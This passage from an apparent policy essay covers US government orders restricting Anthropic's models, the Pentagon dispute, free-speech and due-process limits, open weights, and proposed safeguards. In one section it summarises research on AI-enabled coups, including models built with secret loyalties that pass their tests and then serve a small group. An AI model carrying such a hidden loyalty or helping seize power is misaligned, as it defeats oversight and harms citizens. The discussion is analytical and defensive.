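Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and finds the authority at least plausible. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking such answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Fable's filters could not be trusted to stop them, and the facts on that point are disputed.

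The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to block.

### One letter and its effects

The order is the clearest evidence so far that rules aimed at producers can work fast. The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the letter, even though Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

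The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received a letter. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, a process that Sam Altman publicly called less than optimal. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, and a person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The executive order of June 2 had made testing voluntary. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits David Sacks with keeping licences out of it, but ten days later he was defending a different order that required one.

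With five leading developers, every company will notice what a government does to one of them, so the government hardly needs a general rule. That saves time, but the companies have to guess what the rule is. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had followed the notice process in the export law, and who would decide when access could return. The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. All three want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they could not tell what standard it had applied.

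### The Pentagon's demand

Four months earlier, the government had instead tried to make Anthropic supply more. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not foreseen the second.

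On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies the military needs, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

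After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in March and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures. Its main claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the copies on military systems don't change once installed, and Anthropic can't reach them. The government no longer defended the claim.

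Lin's ruling may not last. Axios expected an appeal in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) and reported that Anthropic was fighting a second designation, under another law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused in April to suspend the second designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

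No public document proves that the June order was more of the same punishment. Hegseth gave reason to suspect it when he praised the order and said it vindicated his decision to throw the company out, but Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes a post in which Sacks denied any connection. A published reason for the order would have made the suspicion easier to test.

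In the Pentagon case, a judge took 27 days to block the government's measures and six months to reach a final ruling. The June order lasted 18 days, less time than either step took.

### Too much power in the state, or in the companies

These cases feed a fear that whoever runs the government could switch off or take over the few companies that make the best AI. The opposite fear is that the companies could become strong enough to ignore the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat both as one problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. The paper describes three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could make their cooperation unnecessary:

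- A head of state or a general replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into a model, which then passes its tests and goes into the army or the civil service.
- A small group in a company or a government keeps exclusive use of the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

All three are easier with few producers, because fewer people have to go along with the plan or fail to notice it. The February dispute was a mild example of a supplier refusing. Anthropic's refusal had limited effect because Hegseth could tell the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. A government that wants an AI system for mass surveillance needs only one willing company. If all five refused, they would have a veto over military policy that no voter had given them, which was roughly Trump's complaint about Anthropic. Congress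 could spare everyone this choice by deciding which military and surveillance uses of AI are lawful.

For now, there is more evidence for fearing the state than for fearing the companies. Anthropic obeyed an order the same evening it arrived, despite thinking it mistaken. The best reason to worry about the companies is that they keep their strongest models in-house for months, and outsiders know little about what the models do there.

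### Whether open weights protect against either

Supporters of open release often present it as insurance against this kind of power. It works fairly well against a shutdown. A foreign firm that lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have moved to an open-weight model that no official could withdraw. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that weights already downloaded have none. Some governments drew a similar lesson. European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that other countries might decide not to build on US AI.

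Open models offer limited protection because most customers depend on a host to run them, and a government can give orders to hosts in its own territory. The US government could order an American host to stop serving a startup in Ohio, but it could not give that order to a German host serving a company in Germany. Open models are also some months behind, although this mattered less than usual in June because Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the government.

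Releasing a model's weights does not stop a government from using the model in ways its developer forbids. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in a contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. The Pentagon still had to ask Anthropic to remove the limits, and the dispute became public. If Claude's weights had been available for anyone to download, the Pentagon would not have needed to ask.

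Open weights help a little against a plot inside a company. Outsiders could test a published model for secret loyalties, which they can't do properly through the company's own interface. But researchers can't yet read a model's intentions from its weights, so the tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Publication also does nothing about a stronger model that the company hasn't released, or about the million or so chips the company could use to run it.

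### Free speech and fair procedure

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts would treat a law requiring approval before a developer could release a model. Courts would first have to decide whether the law restricts speech at all. In a 1990s case about an encryption program, judges protected the source code, which programmers read and discuss, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code. Mark and Scher think training algorithms resemble source code, and that weights, trillions of numbers that no human reads, resemble object code. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it.

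If they are right, a ban on publishing weights would face a smaller constitutional obstacle than a ban on using a hosted model, although hosted models are much easier to shut down in practice.

Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before it happens. English press licensing was the classic example. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not shown direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a district judge did stop a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

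Mark and Scher place model licensing in a milder category, because a licence regulates release without forbidding it. Courts have accepted licensing of speech when it comes with four protections: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The June order would fail at least the first, because Lutnick gave no standard, so a company can't show that it meets one.

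The content of the safety test also affects which legal standard the government must meet. If a law applies regardless of what a model outputs, the government has to show that the law substantially serves an important interest. If the law singles out particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher still think a narrow rule about weapons could survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that any attack was coming.

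Due process is a separate requirement, and it applies even if models aren't speech. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far more safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault. Judge Lin weighed these factors for the Pentagon's measures and held that the government had to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let Anthropic reply, at least in writing. The Pentagon's memo rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a reply.

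The government's best defence of the June order would be that it can act first in a real emergency. A public model that can write cyberweapons is a better reason for haste than a contract dispute. But if Anthropic's tests are right, officials left several other models online that could do the same, which weakens the claim of an emergency.

Legal authority is another difficulty, because courts now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Nine months before the order, Mark and Scher concluded that no agency had the power to approve or block frontier models. They thought the Defense Production Act wouldn't grant that power, because Congress wrote the law to secure supplies, not to restrict them. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to serve the military was closer to the law's purpose, but nobody has tested it in court.

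Even a new agency would struggle to keep up with AI development. White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and open-weight models trail closed ones by less than that. The delay helps explain why officials used a letter instead. Congress could shorten the process by exempting an AI regulator from some of these steps.

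### Scarce frequencies and costly newspapers

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that the small number of producers matters less legally than one might expect, though supporters of regulation often rely on it.

*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) began when a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on a journalist, Fred Cook, and refused him the free reply time that federal rules required. The station argued that the rules violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court upheld them because there were far more would-be broadcasters than frequencies. Since the government had to exclude some of them, it could require licence holders to give airtime to others.

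In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), a candidate for the Florida legislature demanded space to answer hostile editorials under a state law that gave him that right. His lawyers argued that newspapers had become a concentrated industry, that many cities had only one, and that starting a rival cost too much for almost anyone. The Court described this argument at length and accepted much of the history, but it unanimously struck down the law because the government could not tell editors what to print, even if there were few of them.

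The difference is the source of the scarcity. Nature limits the radio spectrum, while newspapers, like frontier models, were few because they were expensive to produce. The Court confirmed this reading in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a cable television case, when it refused to extend the *Red Lion* rule to an industry that was concentrated for economic reasons. The current chip shortage is a physical limit of sorts, but manufacturers can make more chips.

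A law telling developers which opinions their models must present would probably fail a First Amendment challenge, even in a market of five companies. A law requiring tests for help with weapons has a better chance because its justification is the danger, which doesn't depend on the number of developers. Concentration only makes such a law easier to enforce. Governments can also use competition law. In 1945 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the Associated Press and rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected it.

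### Safeguards on the power to stop a model

Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set the standards and the process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Several proposals already exist for what such a law should contain.

| Safeguard | Who supports it | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that sets the standard | Rozenshtein, Mark and Scher, Anthropic | Lutnick used export law in a new way |
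| Notice, evidence and a chance to reply | Judge Lin, in the Pentagon case | Phone calls, whose content the two sides dispute |
| Published reasons and conditions for lifting an order | Just Security | None in the letter |
| The same test for every developer | Anthropic | An order to one company |
| A time limit | FRONTIER Act | "Until further notice" |
| Court review, with the burden on the government | Mark and Scher, Anthropic's draft bill | A customer sued after 11 days |

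A time limit alone would have made no difference to Anthropic, because a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls did. The quick hearing the act allows would have helped more, since Anthropic says that by the night of the shutdown it had already seen other models find the same flaws. A hearing would not have to slow the government down, because officials could stop a model within hours and justify the decision within days.

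Published reasons could give attackers useful hints, so Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department describe only the kind of threat, the steps that would remove it and the chance that other models pose the same threat. The department could do this without publishing the jailbreak. The members of Congress offered to hear the rest in a classified meeting.

Officials would also need an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The companies being judged shouldn't decide the final version of the scale, but a government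 testing body such as CAISI could adopt and adjust it.

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defense bill, before Congress in July, that would forbid the Pentagon to label an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms. Even with such a law, a government could punish a company by other means, such as cancelling its contracts, and the Pentagon could still buy from another company, as Judge Lin agreed it may.

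Court review and time limits restrain the state but do little to stop a plot inside a company. To guard against such plots, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules on what a developer's own staff may ask its models to do, and wider sharing of the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden flaw cannot spread through the whole state. Hegseth's ban, had it stood, would have worked against this by cutting the US military off from one of the two developers whose public models now lead the Epoch index.
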